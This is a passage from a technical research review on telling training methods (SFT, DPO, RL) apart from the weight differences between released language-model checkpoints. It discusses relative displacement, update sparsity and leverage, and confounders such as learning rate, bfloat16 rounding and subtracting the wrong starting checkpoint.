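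Even when the method is right, a weight difference is misleading if the researcher subtracts the wrong checkpoint. This may have happened with Zephyr. Mukherjee and colleagues treat its DPO stage as having had no SFT before it and report that 7.7% of the weights stayed the same. Shiromani subtracts the SFT checkpoint that Hugging Face published and gets 26%. The papers count unchanged weights differently, but that doesn't explain the gap. Mukherjee and colleagues ignore changes of up to 0.00001, while Shiromani requires the stored values to be identical, so Mukherjee and colleagues should find more unchanged weights.

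The most likely explanation is that Mukherjee and colleagues subtracted the Mistral base model and so counted the changes from SFT as part of DPO, although neither paper says this. They use Zephyr as evidence that DPO changes most of the weights when its data is unlike what the model would write itself. They also list a Llama 3.1 8B model with 6.8% of its weights unchanged, so the argument doesn't depend on Zephyr alone.

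Merged checkpoints cause a subtler error. Ai2 averaged two mid-training runs of the Olmo 3 32B base model, then averaged the last three checkpoints of its long-document stage. The 7B model's mid-training was a single run. The final Think SFT checkpoint is a weighted average of two checkpoints trained with different learning rates. If both runs began from the same weights, then

$$\Delta_{\text{merged}}=a\,\Delta_1+(1-a)\,\Delta_2$$

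where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the weight differences of the two runs and a is the share given to the first. Suppose the two differences are equally large, their cosine similarity is 0.6, and each gets half the weight. The merged difference is then about 11% smaller than either of them. Neither run ever passed through the released weights, so repeating just one of them wouldn't reproduce the release.

The Instruct line needs checking too, because its model card lists Think datasets, so Instruct SFT may have started from a Think checkpoint. If it did, subtracting the base model's weights from the Instruct SFT checkpoint would count the Think training as part of Instruct SFT. Researchers can subtract each candidate starting point from the Instruct SFT checkpoint and compare the sizes of the differences, since a checkpoint usually lies closer to its real starting point. Where the training configuration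 is public, it is better evidence.

Sometimes the checkpoint a training stage started from isn't available. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran the mid-training and post-training of OLMo 2 1B to study whether people can tell which documents a model was trained on. They found that the default download of the base model matches neither the end of pretraining nor the end of any of the three mid-training runs. Ai2 calls those runs "ingredients", so the default is probably their average. According to Ai2's log, its SFT run began from a checkpoint it hasn't published, so nobody outside Ai2 can be sure of computing this model's SFT weight difference correctly. The DPO weight difference is safer to compute because Ai2 published the SFT checkpoint before it.

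### Testing a label by rerunning the recipe

The most direct test of a label is to rerun the published recipe and compare the resulting weight difference with the released one. Running a different recipe as well helps confirm that the comparison can detect a mismatch.

Shiromani ran the DPO recipe for OLMo 2 1B twice from the released SFT checkpoint, with the data in a different order each time. The recipe uses length-normalised DPO, which replaces the total log-probability of each answer with the average per token, so long answers don't count for more just because they are long. It sets β to 5, the batch size to 128 pairs and the peak learning rate to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, and makes one pass through 378,301 preference pairs. Each run took 2,955 steps and 8.6 hours on two H100 GPUs.

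Shiromani compared several properties of the weight differences. Relative displacement is the size of the difference divided by the size of the starting weights. Leverage measures how much more the difference changes the model's outputs than a random change of the same size. Sign-scrambled leverage replaces the random change with the same weight difference after its plus and minus signs are shuffled. The table gives update sparsity after rounding the rerun weights to the release's number format.

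| Measurement | Ai2's release | First rerun | Second rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative displacement | 0.0008520 | 0.0008594 | 0.0008547 |
| Leverage | 1,452 | 1,447 | 1,504 |
| Sign-scrambled leverage | 1,012 | 1,118 | 1,157 |
| Update sparsity | 47.9% | 47.8% | 47.9% |

The reruns come within 1% of the released displacement and 4% of the released leverage. The gap in sign-scrambled leverage is larger because of how Ai2 stored the weights. Rounding the reruns brings their sign-scrambled leverage to 1,018 and 1,040, within 3% of the release.

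The test did not accept just any DPO run. With common default settings and a different preference dataset, DPO from the same SFT checkpoint gave a leverage of 237 to 311 at about the same displacement, roughly a fifth of the value from Ai2's recipe. Shiromani then changed one part of the recipe at a time in shorter runs. Leverage fell by a factor of 5.5 to 7.3 without the length-normalised loss and by a factor of 1.8 without Ai2's data. Cutting the maximum text length from 2,048 to 768 tokens changed leverage by less than 4%. A match is therefore good evidence for the loss and fairly good evidence for the data, but little evidence about text length.

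The result supports the label and the starting checkpoint for this stage. It doesn't show that the individual weights match, because quite different weight differences could give the same four measurements. Few other stages will be rerun this way. This rerun took little compute because the model is small, whereas post-training Olmo 3 Think 32B took about nine days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, including the trial runs.

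### When the code and the logs disagree

A rerun also depends on the published recipe being the one the developer used. Banaei and colleagues compared their rerun with Ai2's logs for OLMo 2 1B and found that the SFT runs differed in one important setting. The version of Ai2's code they used averages the loss over the answer tokens in each small batch by default, whereas Ai2's run summed it.

This changes which answers influence training most. If one small batch contains 100 answer tokens and another contains 2,000, averaging gives each token in the first batch twenty times the weight of a token in the second, while summing weights them equally. Anyone who relied on the default would therefore give short answers more weight than they had when the released model was trained. Banaei and colleagues used the same setting for both models they compared, so it shouldn't bias their comparison.

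Other settings are uncertain too:

- The mid-training configuration sets the strength of a small stabilising penalty to 10⁻⁵, but the training program ignored this and used 10⁻⁴. The configuration saved with Ai2's checkpoints doesn't record which version of the program Ai2 used, so its own run may or may not have had the same fault.
- The names of Ai2's two RLVR experiments give learning rates of 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 9 × 10⁻⁷, while the published commands set 5 × 10⁻⁷. The logged settings for those runs aren't public.

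A failed rerun is only weak evidence that a label such as "SFT" or "RLVR" is wrong, because the researcher may have run a slightly different recipe from the developer's.

The DPO reproduction seems to have differed from Ai2's run. Banaei and colleagues report that Ai2's logged run took 2,905 steps, 50 fewer than Shiromani's. Their matching configuration also limits the size of each gradient (the computed direction and strength of an update), whereas Shiromani assumed no limit. The reruns still came very close to the release, which supports the method label but also shows that a close match can't confirm every setting.

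### A label with several parts

A single class per checkpoint can't record all this. A better label would list each training method the model was exposed to, with amounts where the developer gives them. It would also include the starting checkpoint, any merges, and whether the evidence is a declaration, a log or a successful rerun.

The table applies the exposure part to some of the models discussed here. Its entries are cumulative because a test on a finished model has to account for every stage the model went through, whereas a test on a weight difference only has to account for what the stage being tested added.

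| Checkpoint | Answers to imitate | Preference pairs | Scores on its own answers | Text from RL-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | None added | No | No | No |
| Olmo 3 7B base | In mid-training | No | No | In mid-training |
| Olmo 3 7B Think SFT | Mid-training and SFT | No | No | Mid-training and most SFT answers |
| Olmo 3 7B Think DPO | Mid-training and SFT | Yes | No | As above, plus preferred answers |
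| Olmo 3 7B Think, final | Mid-training and SFT | Yes | Yes | As for Think DPO |
| Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero Math | In mid-training | No | Yes | In mid-training |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B after rejection sampling | Its own correct answers; base data unknown | Unknown before this stage | Yes, to select answers | Unknown |

The labels need to keep "unknown" as a separate value. Meta hasn't published the training data of Llama 3.1, so it is unknown whether a Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint, which is built on Llama 3.1, was trained on text from RL-trained teachers. Labeling it as a negative example would make a correct detection count as a false positive.

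Researchers can then score a classifier against each column. Suppose it flags both the Think SFT and the RL-Zero Math checkpoints. Both flags are correct according to the last column, but only the RL-Zero flag is correct according to the column for scores on the model's own answers. Researchers would next run the classifier on the Olmo 3 7B base model and on Pythia. If it flags the base model but not Pythia, it may be detecting text from RL-trained teachers, or just instruction data, rather than RL applied to the model itself.

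## What weight differences between released checkpoints show

The simplest forensic measurements compare the weights of two neighbouring checkpoints and so reflect only the training stage between them.

### From two checkpoints to three numbers

A checkpoint stores its weights in named tables called tensors, with several for each layer of the model. The researcher finds the difference between each tensor in the later checkpoint and the tensor of the same name in the starting checkpoint. For one Olmo 3 RL-Zero model, standard software didn't recognise the configuration, so Shiromani read the tensors from the files by name, and every one matched. Some models use the same tensor to read tokens and to score possible next tokens, and the researcher has to count it only once.

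For a 7B model, the subtraction gives about seven billion numbers, which researchers reduce to a few summary measurements. The first is relative displacement:

$$\Delta=W_1-W_0,\qquad d=\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\lVert W_0\rVert}$$

W₀ stands for the starting weights, W₁ for the later ones and Δ for the weight difference. The double bars mean size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. For example, if a model had only four weights, 1, −2, 2 and 4, their size would be 5. If training changed the last two to 2.03 and 4.04, the weight difference would be 0, 0, 0.03 and 0.04. Its size would be 0.05, so the relative displacement would be 0.05/5, or 1%.

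Update sparsity is the share of weights that stayed the same, which is 50% in this example:

$$s=\frac{\text{number of weights with } W_{1,i}=W_{0,i}}{\text{number of weights}}$$

Real models need a rule for when two values count as equal. Most developers publish weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits, in which the gap between neighbouring values grows with the values themselves. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, object that a fixed tolerance, such as the 0.00001 of Mukherjee and colleagues, misleads. A weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 would count as unchanged, although bfloat16 has more than a hundred values in between. They count a weight as unchanged only if

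$$|W_{1,i}-W_{0,i}|\le 0.001\cdot\max\big(|W_{0,i}|,|W_{1,i}|\big)$$

Neighbouring bfloat16 values differ by at least about 0.4%, so in practice this rule accepts only identical stored values, as Shiromani's does.

Leverage requires running the model. At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and turns these scores into probabilities. If a weight change raises every logit equally, the probabilities stay the same, so what matters is how unequally the logits move. Suppose two tokens have a probability of 50% each, and their logits change by +0.1 and −0.1. The variance of these changes is 0.01. Half of that, 0.005, is approximately the KL divergence between the new and old probabilities, a standard measure of how far apart they are. Shiromani uses this approximation to define

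$$c(\Delta)=\frac{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(J_t\Delta)\big]}{d^2},\qquad \text{leverage}=\frac{c(\Delta)}{c(\text{random})}$$

J_tΔ is a linear approximation of the change in the logits at position t. The variance is taken over tokens with probabilities p_t, and E_t averages over all positions. For small weight changes, the effect on the outputs grows with the square of the distance, so dividing by d² gives the effect per unit of squared distance. The second formula compares this result with the average for random weight changes from the same starting checkpoint. A leverage of 1 means training changed the outputs as much as a random weight change of the same size would on average.

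Shiromani averaged over about 51,000 tokens of web pages, chat, mathematics and code, and usually drew six random changes for each starting checkpoint. Measuring one weight difference for a 7B model took just over a minute on one H200 GPU.

### The survey of released stages

Shiromani's October 2026 survey applies all three measurements to released checkpoints of Olmo 3, Tülu 3, Zephyr and OLMo 2.

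| Model | Stage | Relative displacement | Update sparsity | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Late pretraining to final base | 0.383 | 0% | 0.95 |
| Olmo 3 7B | End of pretraining to final base | 0.371 | 0% | 0.78 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Instruct SFT | 0.162 | 1% | 5.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Think SFT | 0.150 | 1% | 5.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | RL-Zero, mathematics | 0.00127 | 58% | 710 |
| Olmo 3 7B | RL-Zero, code | 0.00151 | 53% | 388 |
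| Olmo 3 7B | RL-Zero, instruction following | 0.00138 | 55% | 419 |
| Olmo 3 7B | RL-Zero, general chat | 0.00064 | 72% | 1,508 |
| Olmo 3 7B | RL-Zero, mixture | 0.00090 | 67% | 1,018 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Instruct DPO | 0.00088 | 67% | 6,165 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Instruct RLVR | 0.00108 | 61% | 665 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Think DPO | 0.00038 | 79% | 3,304 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Think RLVR | 0.00081 | 68% | 410 |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 0.00084 | 76% | 22,570 |
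| Tülu 3 8B | RLVR | 0.00071 | 79% | 621 |
| Zephyr 7B | DPO | 0.00140 | 26% | 378 |
| OLMo 2 1B | DPO | 0.00085 | 48% | 1,452 |
| OLMo 2 1B | RLVR | 0.00053 | 60% | 563 |

The clearest result is that even the smaller SFT stage moved the weights about a hundred times as far as the largest DPO or RL stage that followed.

A training stage with high leverage can still have a small total effect, because the change in outputs is roughly proportional to leverage times displacement squared. Think SFT and RL-Zero on mathematics are directly comparable because both started from the Olmo 3 7B base. The product is about 0.12 for SFT (5.4 × 0.150²) and about 0.0011 for RL-Zero (710 × 0.00127²), so SFT changed the outputs around a hundred times as much despite its much lower leverage. This ratio is rough because the approximation works best for small changes.

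The survey includes only two SFT stages, both from Olmo 3 7B. Shiromani measured the weight change for Instruct SFT relative to the base model, so if Ai2 started that stage from a Think checkpoint, both measurements include the Think training.

Results from other models support the finding about size, though the gap varies. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, examined 29 training stages from 12 model lines, including OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Zephyr and several Qwen models. Where DPO or RL followed SFT, the weight change from the later stage was between 0.4% and 17% of the size of the total change from the base model.

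Pretraining is harder to identify from displacement, which depends on how many steps separate the two checkpoints. Two Olmo 3 pretraining checkpoints 100,814 steps apart have a relative displacement of 0.156, which is between the values for the two SFT stages. Leverage distinguishes pretraining from SFT better if the test text is ordinary prose. On WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles, leverage is about 0.9 to 1.5 for Olmo 3 pretraining checkpoints at least 30,000 steps apart, up to 5 or 6 for those around 1,000 steps apart, and 10 and 13 for the two SFT stages.

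The second row of the table covers only Ai2's training after the main pretraining stage, including the mid-training on instructions and written-out reasoning, but its leverage is still 0.78. If a developer mixes instruction data into a much larger body of ordinary text, the weight difference may look like pretraining and show no sign of the instructions.

### How many weights a stage leaves unchanged

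Researchers have studied update sparsity more than leverage, partly because they can compute it without running the model. Mukherjee and colleagues mostly used checkpoints released by different developers, so the training method varied along with the data, learning rate and starting model. They found that RL and preference training changed weights in nearly all layers, though the normalization weights hardly changed. A researcher therefore can't find an RL stage by looking for one heavily altered layer.

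Their figures depend heavily on the tolerance for small changes. One Mistral model trained with PPO has 80.8% of its weights unchanged under their usual tolerance, but only 52.5% when the tolerance is a thousand times smaller. Their appendix also includes a preference-trained Mistral model at 53% under the usual tolerance, well below the range in their main comparison. Encouragingly, though, they found 76% of Tülu 3 8B's weights unchanged after DPO under the strictest tolerance, the same figure as in Shiromani's later survey.

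Zhu and colleagues applied their stricter rule to a newer set of models, mostly trained for mathematics and code. SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% of the weights unchanged, and RL left 36% to 92%. The gap between these ranges looks usable for telling SFT from RL, but all five RL models below 60% began from the same checkpoint, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

*Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a third survey, also used the fixed tolerance and found overlap between SFT and RL models. In one SFT model, 60.4% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 46.5% in one RL model.

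| Survey | Rule for "unchanged" | SFT stages | Later or direct RL and preference stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Change of at most 0.00001 | 3 stages, 6–15% | 10 stages, 68.5–96% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Same bfloat16 value | 3 stages, 0.6–18.8% | 12 RL stages, 36–92% |
| Wu and colleagues | Change of at most 0.00001 | 6 stages, 2–60% | 7 RL stages, 47–86% |
| Shiromani | Same stored value | 2 stages, 1% | 5 DPO stages, 26–79%; 9 RL stages, 53–79% |

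A cut-off from one survey can't simply be applied to another. Two RL models, DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, appear in both of the middle rows. Zhu and colleagues report that 53.8% and 45.5% of the models' weights are unchanged, while Wu and colleagues report 77.4% and 70.3% because they use a looser rule for counting a weight as unchanged.

The overlap between SFT and RL in Wu and colleagues' results comes from pooling models with different starting checkpoints. Among models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the highest update sparsity for SFT is 60.4% and the lowest for RL is 70.3%. Among those trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the corresponding values are 21.8% and 46.5%. A cut-off can separate SFT from RL within each group, but no single cut-off works for both groups. An inspector should therefore calibrate update sparsity on models with the same starting checkpoint wherever possible.

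High sparsity still wouldn't prove that a model was trained with RL, because on-policy distillation, the teacher-guided training in Instella-MoE's last stage, can leave a similar share of weights unchanged. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) reports that one such run from the same DeepSeek checkpoint left 70% to 76% of the weights unchanged, almost exactly within the RL range in Wu and colleagues' survey. An SFT run from that checkpoint left 29% to 43% unchanged, although it lasted 2,800 steps and the distillation run lasted only 150.

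Ordinary training settings, such as learning rate and number format, also affect sparsity. Ai2 used a learning rate ten times higher for Tülu 3 8B's SFT than for its DPO, according to *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026). *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that RL updates changed under 1% of a model's weights in bfloat16 but over 99% in the more precise 32-bit copy.

### Which weights change, and in what direction

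Different RL runs share only part of their pattern of weight changes, so a test can't rely on every run changing the same weights in the same direction. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a DPO run with a different random seed and found that about 60% of the weights changed by one run had also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. They also found overlap between methods. Of the weights that a DPO run changed, 59% had also changed in an RL run from the same SFT checkpoint, compared with 23% expected by chance. The locations of the changes may therefore reveal more about the starting model than about the method.

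Wu and colleagues compared pairs of RL models trained from the same checkpoint and found that their weight differences from that checkpoint were nearly perpendicular in almost every layer. Knowing the direction of one RL update would therefore help little in recognising another.

A more detailed approach examines how training changed each weight matrix as a whole. A mathematical tool called singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into routes, each of which leads from an input pattern to an output pattern with a certain strength. Qi and colleagues express the weight difference in terms of the starting matrix's routes:

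$$W_0=U_0\Sigma_0V_0^\top,\qquad P=U_0^\top\Delta V_0$$

The columns of V₀ are the input patterns, the columns of U₀ are the output patterns they map to, and Σ₀ holds the strength of each pairing. The diagonal entries of P show how training changed the strength of existing pairings, and the off-diagonal entries show how it connected inputs to different outputs. For matrices that aren't square, part of Δ can fall outside these patterns.

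Zhu and colleagues argue that this structure distinguishes the methods because SFT disturbs the strengths and main directions of a matrix, while RL largely preserves them. Qi and colleagues found no such clean split. The strengths before and after each training stage, including SFT, had a cosine similarity above 0.9999. Cosine similarity doesn't detect a change that scales every strength equally, so this comparison can't settle the matter. But the diagonal part of the weight difference, which would reflect such scaling, didn't distinguish SFT from RL either.

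Qi and colleagues also discuss two 14B models from the UniReason project, one trained with SFT and the other with RL. They found the two weight differences nearly identical in direction and size, and concluded that the data and amount of training matter more than the algorithm's name. This result may come from subtracting the wrong checkpoint. They list the starting point as Qwen3-14B, Alibaba's finished assistant, while Zhu and colleagues list Qwen3-14B-Base. If the base model is correct, subtracting the assistant gives

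$$W_{\text{RL}}-W_{\text{assistant}}=(W_{\text{base}}-W_{\text{assistant}})+\Delta_{\text{RL}}$$

The SFT version would contain the same first term. If that term is much larger than the changes from UniReason's own training, the two results will look almost identical whatever the training did.

The sparsity figures suggest that this is what happened. Zhu and colleagues found 68.3% of the weights unchanged in the RL model and 18.8% in the SFT model. That many weights are unlikely to match a starting checkpoint by chance. One of the papers may have misprinted the model's name, but until someone checks, the pair is weak evidence that SFT and RL change the weights in the same way.

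### A leverage threshold for DPO and reinforcement learning

In Shiromani's survey, DPO and RL both move the weights by around 0.1%, and their ranges of update sparsity overlap, so neither displacement nor sparsity separates the two methods. Leverage separates them better, as a simple threshold shows.

If a stage is known to be either DPO or RL, one rule is to label it DPO when its leverage exceeds 1,000 and RL otherwise. This rule correctly labels the DPO and RLVR stages of OLMo 2 1B, which have leverages of 1,452 and 563, as well as those of Tülu 3 and both Olmo 3 lines. But it mislabels Zephyr's DPO stage, with a leverage of only 378, as RL, and it mislabels two RL-Zero models as DPO, the general chat version at 1,508 and the mixture at 1,018.

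The rule gets 11 of the 14 stages right. Labelling every stage RL would get nine right. Raising the threshold to 1,100 classifies the RL-Zero mixture correctly, but no threshold gets more than 12 right, because Zephyr's DPO has lower leverage than any RL stage in the survey and RL-Zero on general chat has higher leverage than OLMo 2's DPO.

All the correct DPO labels come from Ai2's models, in which DPO follows SFT and comes before RLVR. In each of these four lines, DPO's leverage is between 2.6 and 36 times that of the RLVR stage after it. The errors appear when the developer or the order of the stages changes. Leverage also stayed well below 1,000 in the more ordinary DPO recipe that Shiromani ran from OLMo 2 1B's SFT checkpoint, so the rule would label that RL too. High leverage in the released models may therefore reflect Ai2's DPO recipes more than DPO in general.

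Changing the test text can reverse the result. On a short set of worked mathematics problems, OLMo 2 1B's DPO stage has a leverage of 1,247 and its RLVR stage 1,354, so the rule labels both DPO. On WikiText the values are 733 and 77, so the rule labels both RL. A published threshold is therefore of little use without the exact text its developers used to calibrate it.

Because of this sensitivity, comparing leverage across texts might help an inspector guess which tasks a developer used for RL. The RL-Zero model trained on mathematics has 19 times as much leverage on the mathematics problems as on WikiText, while the ratio for the other four RL-Zero models is between 2 and 5. But Ai2 released only one RL-Zero model for each task in the survey, so this approach needs testing on more runs.

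Shiromani also measured whether the larger weight changes are concentrated in the weights to which the outputs are most sensitive. A value of 1 means they are not. The Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 DPO stages have values from 2.2 to 5.3, while all nine RL stages are below 2. A cut-off of 2 would not mislabel any other stage in this survey as DPO, but it would miss the DPO stages of OLMo 2 (1.27) and Zephyr (0.80). Rounding can inflate the value by erasing small changes, so the highest values may partly reflect how Ai2 stored the weights.

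### Which stages separate

In the released checkpoints, relative displacement easily distinguishes SFT from later DPO or RL, and update sparsity usually does too. Leverage measured on prose also distinguishes long stretches of pretraining from SFT. DPO and RL can only partly be distinguished from each other, and mainly within Ai2's own recipes.

RL-Zero and RLVR after DPO overlap on all three measurements. Leverage ranges from 388 to 1,508 for RL-Zero and from 410 to 665 for RLVR after DPO, and both move the weights by roughly 0.05% to 0.15%. An inspector who has only the weight difference therefore can't tell whether SFT came before the RL. The overlap does help a test for RL itself, because it suggests that the measurements depend little on where RL comes in the sequence.

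The gap in leverage between SFT and RL in the released models may depend on how far training moved the weights, since all their SFT stages moved them a long way. When Shiromani trained a 7B Qwen model with SFT at a very low learning rate, its leverage was 804 at a displacement of 0.0005, well within the range for released RL stages, and 235 at 0.001.

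## Learning rate, number format and other causes of the same weight pattern

A very low learning rate was enough to give that SFT run the leverage of an RL stage. The learning rate scales every change to the weights, and developers usually set it much higher for SFT than for DPO or RL. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) post-trained Olmo 3 7B models with a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 10⁻⁶ for both DPO and RL, 80 times lower. A test that seems to distinguish training methods may therefore be detecting only the settings usually used with them.

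### How rounding hides small steps

Developers mostly train language models with the Adam optimizer or a close variant. For each weight, Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by their typical size. This largely cancels out the scale of the gradients, so if they keep the same sign, the weight moves by about the learning rate at every step. With Zhang and colleagues' settings, that is 0.00008 per step in SFT and 0.000001 in RL.

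Whether such a step shows up in the published weights depends on the number format. Bfloat16 has only 128 values between one power of two and the next. A weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than half that gap rounds back to the old value. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, give a rule of thumb for the smallest visible change:

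$$|\Delta w|\approx\frac{|w|}{256}$$

For a weight of 0.02 this comes to about 0.00008, which is accurate to within a factor of two. Only the SFT step is large enough to change the stored value. The RL step would change a weight of 0.0001, but few weights are that small. In five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, Miahi and Belilovsky found that even at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, about 95% to 98% of the weights were too large for one typical step to change their stored values.

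If the training program kept only the bfloat16 weights, it would lose each of these small steps. Programs therefore normally keep a second copy in a 32-bit format, called the master weights. The program adds every step to this copy and uses a bfloat16 rounding of it for the model's calculations. A weight of 0.02 then needs about 60 steps of 0.000001 in the same direction before its bfloat16 value changes. Steps in opposite directions cancel, so the bfloat16 values of many weights never change.

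This is why *SparseRL-Sync* found such a large gap between the two copies of a Qwen model with 30 billion weights. The gap was about the same under five RL set-ups. In one of them, the share of weights that each update visibly changed varied by a factor of 37 depending on the number format alone: 0.6% in bfloat16, 2.4% in float16, which has more closely spaced values, and 0.07% in an 8-bit format.

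These figures are for single updates, so they can't be compared directly with the sparsity of whole training stages. The same weights tend to change repeatedly. By the tenth update, roughly three quarters of the altered positions in a typical tensor had already changed at least once. If each update instead altered a different 0.6% of the weights, every weight would have changed after about 170 updates.

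### Learning rate as a confounder

Miahi and Belilovsky trained models on mathematics problems with GRPO at a range of learning rates. Higher rates left fewer weights unchanged, whether the checkpoints compared were one step apart or many. The same effect appeared at the start of each run, when the learning rate climbed from zero over the first 20 steps and the share of weights unchanged by a single step fell from nearly 100% to about 98%. That share then recovered to between 99% and 99.5% even though the learning rate stayed at its maximum, which they attribute to Adam's running averages settling.

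In these experiments, RL training became unstable at learning rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶. If RL only works at low learning rates, most RL stages will leave many weights unchanged, which partly supports treating sparse updates as a sign of RL. But developers can also run SFT at a low rate, and a test based on sparsity could then misclassify it as RL.

The best-known comparison of the methods has this problem. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* looked up the learning rates used to train the checkpoints in Mukherjee and colleagues' study.

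| Model | Method | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-2 7B | SFT | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Tülu 3 8B | SFT | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tülu 3 70B | SFT | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tülu 3 8B and 70B | DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Eurus 7B and Llama 3 8B | KTO, a preference method | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3 8B | SimPO, a preference method | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Mistral 7B | ORPO, a preference method | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | RL (GRPO) | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
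| Mistral 7B (Math-Shepherd) | RL (PPO) | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Eurus-2 7B | RL (PRIME) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL (GRPO) | Not disclosed |

The median learning rate is 5 × 10⁻⁶ for SFT and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the rest, so comparing the two groups also means comparing learning rates that typically differ by a factor of ten.

Learning rate can't be the whole explanation, though. The ORPO stage had a higher rate than both Tülu 3 SFT stages, yet it left at least 68.5% of the weights unchanged, compared with at most 15% for the SFT stages. The training method might explain the difference, but so might the length of the runs or the data.

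*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* also reports a controlled experiment that trained Llama models with one billion weights to match the token probabilities of a larger teacher, using either text the teacher had written or text the student wrote during training. Matched runs differed only in the source of the text, and all runs lasted 150 steps. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, between 85% and 90% of the weights were unchanged, compared with between 52% and 60% at 5 × 10⁻⁵. The source of the text mattered much less. In every matched pair, training on the teacher's text left at least as many weights unchanged as training on the student's own.

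A longer experiment, with 1,000 steps of mathematics training on a Qwen model, gave 92% to 93% at the lower rate and 63% to 70% at the higher one. Together these results are good evidence against the idea that a model changes fewer weights simply because it learns from its own answers. They are weaker evidence about RLVR, because the student received a signal from the teacher at every token rather than a single score for the whole answer.

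### Training without a 32-bit copy

Some developers load a model in bfloat16 and train it without master weights, sometimes without realising it, because common software allows this by default. Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with and without master weights on identical data. Without them, 99% of the weights could never change in steps of about the learning rate when that rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷. The share was about 90% at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 36% to 46% at 5 × 10⁻⁵. Rounding alone would therefore make an SFT run at 5 × 10⁻⁶ look about as sparse as the sparsest released RL stages.

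Leverage was also lower in the runs without master weights, by a factor of 1.8 to 7.3 at the same displacement. At a displacement of 0.002, SFT without master weights had a leverage of about 7, compared with 31 or 32 for the runs with master weights.

Training without master weights also distorts the measure of whether the larger changes fall on the weights that affect the outputs most. Among the released checkpoints, only DPO stages had values above 2. In Shiromani's runs without master weights, the value rose to between 5 and 14 at low learning rates, because only small weights could change. A cut-off of 2 could therefore wrongly flag a model as DPO-trained when the number format caused the high value.

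### Leverage at the same displacement

With master weights in place, Shiromani could check how much leverage depends on how far a run has moved the weights. He trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with SFT and with standard DPO at three learning rates, for 600 steps each, and measured the weight difference every 50 steps. Leverage on the mixed test text fell in every run, by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6 for SFT and 1.3 to 1.8 for DPO each time the displacement doubled.

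Leverage also fell during the reruns of Ai2's DPO recipe for OLMo 2 1B, from around 3,300 at a displacement of 0.00029 to around 1,500 at the end, when displacement was about 0.00086. An inspector given an early checkpoint from that stage would measure more than twice the leverage of the finished one, although the method and recipe were the same.

RL gave different results. When Shiromani trained the same Qwen model with GRPO on school mathematics problems, leverage stayed between 200 and 320 at all three learning rates, with no general decline over 150 steps. Leverage stayed between 480 and 620 from step 200 to step 2,600 in OLMo 2 1B's released RLVR checkpoints.

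Much of the gap in leverage between released SFT and RL stages therefore comes from comparing stages that moved the weights by different distances. Released RL stages have roughly 70 to 280 times the leverage of Olmo 3's SFT stages. Shiromani also compared RL stages from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 with an SFT run on Qwen2.5-7B at the same displacements, and the RL stages had only 1.2 to 4.5 times as much leverage.

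### What gives one DPO stage its high leverage

Displacement doesn't fully explain leverage either, since Ai2's DPO recipe for OLMo 2 1B gives far more leverage than a plain one at the same displacement. Removing the length-normalised loss had the largest effect of the single changes described earlier, so the loss alone might be responsible. To test this, Shiromani also added parts of the recipe to the plain run. The table gives the leverage at a displacement of about 0.00084.

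| Loss | Preference data | Batch size and schedule | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | UltraFeedback, a public dataset | 8, constant learning rate | 237–311 |
| Ai2's | UltraFeedback | 8, constant learning rate | 256–271 |
| Standard | Ai2's | 8, constant learning rate | 281–315 |
| Ai2's | Ai2's | 8, constant learning rate | 476–493 |
| Ai2's | Ai2's | 128, rising then falling learning rate | 1,472–1,508 |

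Ai2's loss has almost no effect when added alone. Ai2's loss and data together produce only a third of the full recipe's leverage, so something in the last row's training settings must also contribute.

Shiromani kept Ai2's loss and data, held the learning rate constant at the recipe's peak value and varied only the batch size (the number of preference pairs per step). At a displacement of 0.0004, batches of 128 gave a leverage of about 2,200 and batches of 8 gave about 500. The full recipe gives about 2,700 at the same displacement, so its changing learning rate adds little.

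A large batch has no such effect by itself. With the standard loss on Qwen2.5-0.5B, leverage was between 158 and 188 at a displacement of 0.001 whether the batch size was 8 or 128. So the high leverage of Ai2's DPO stage depends on its loss and batch size together. If a developer declares only "DPO", an inspector cannot predict which of these values to expect.

### How sparsity changes during reinforcement learning

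Update sparsity also falls as RL continues, since small steps have more time to add up. Wu and colleagues followed PPO training in EvoLM's 1B and 4B models and found that the share of weights still equal to their starting values gradually fell. Accuracy went up and down over the same period, so the loss of sparsity doesn't measure how much the model has improved.

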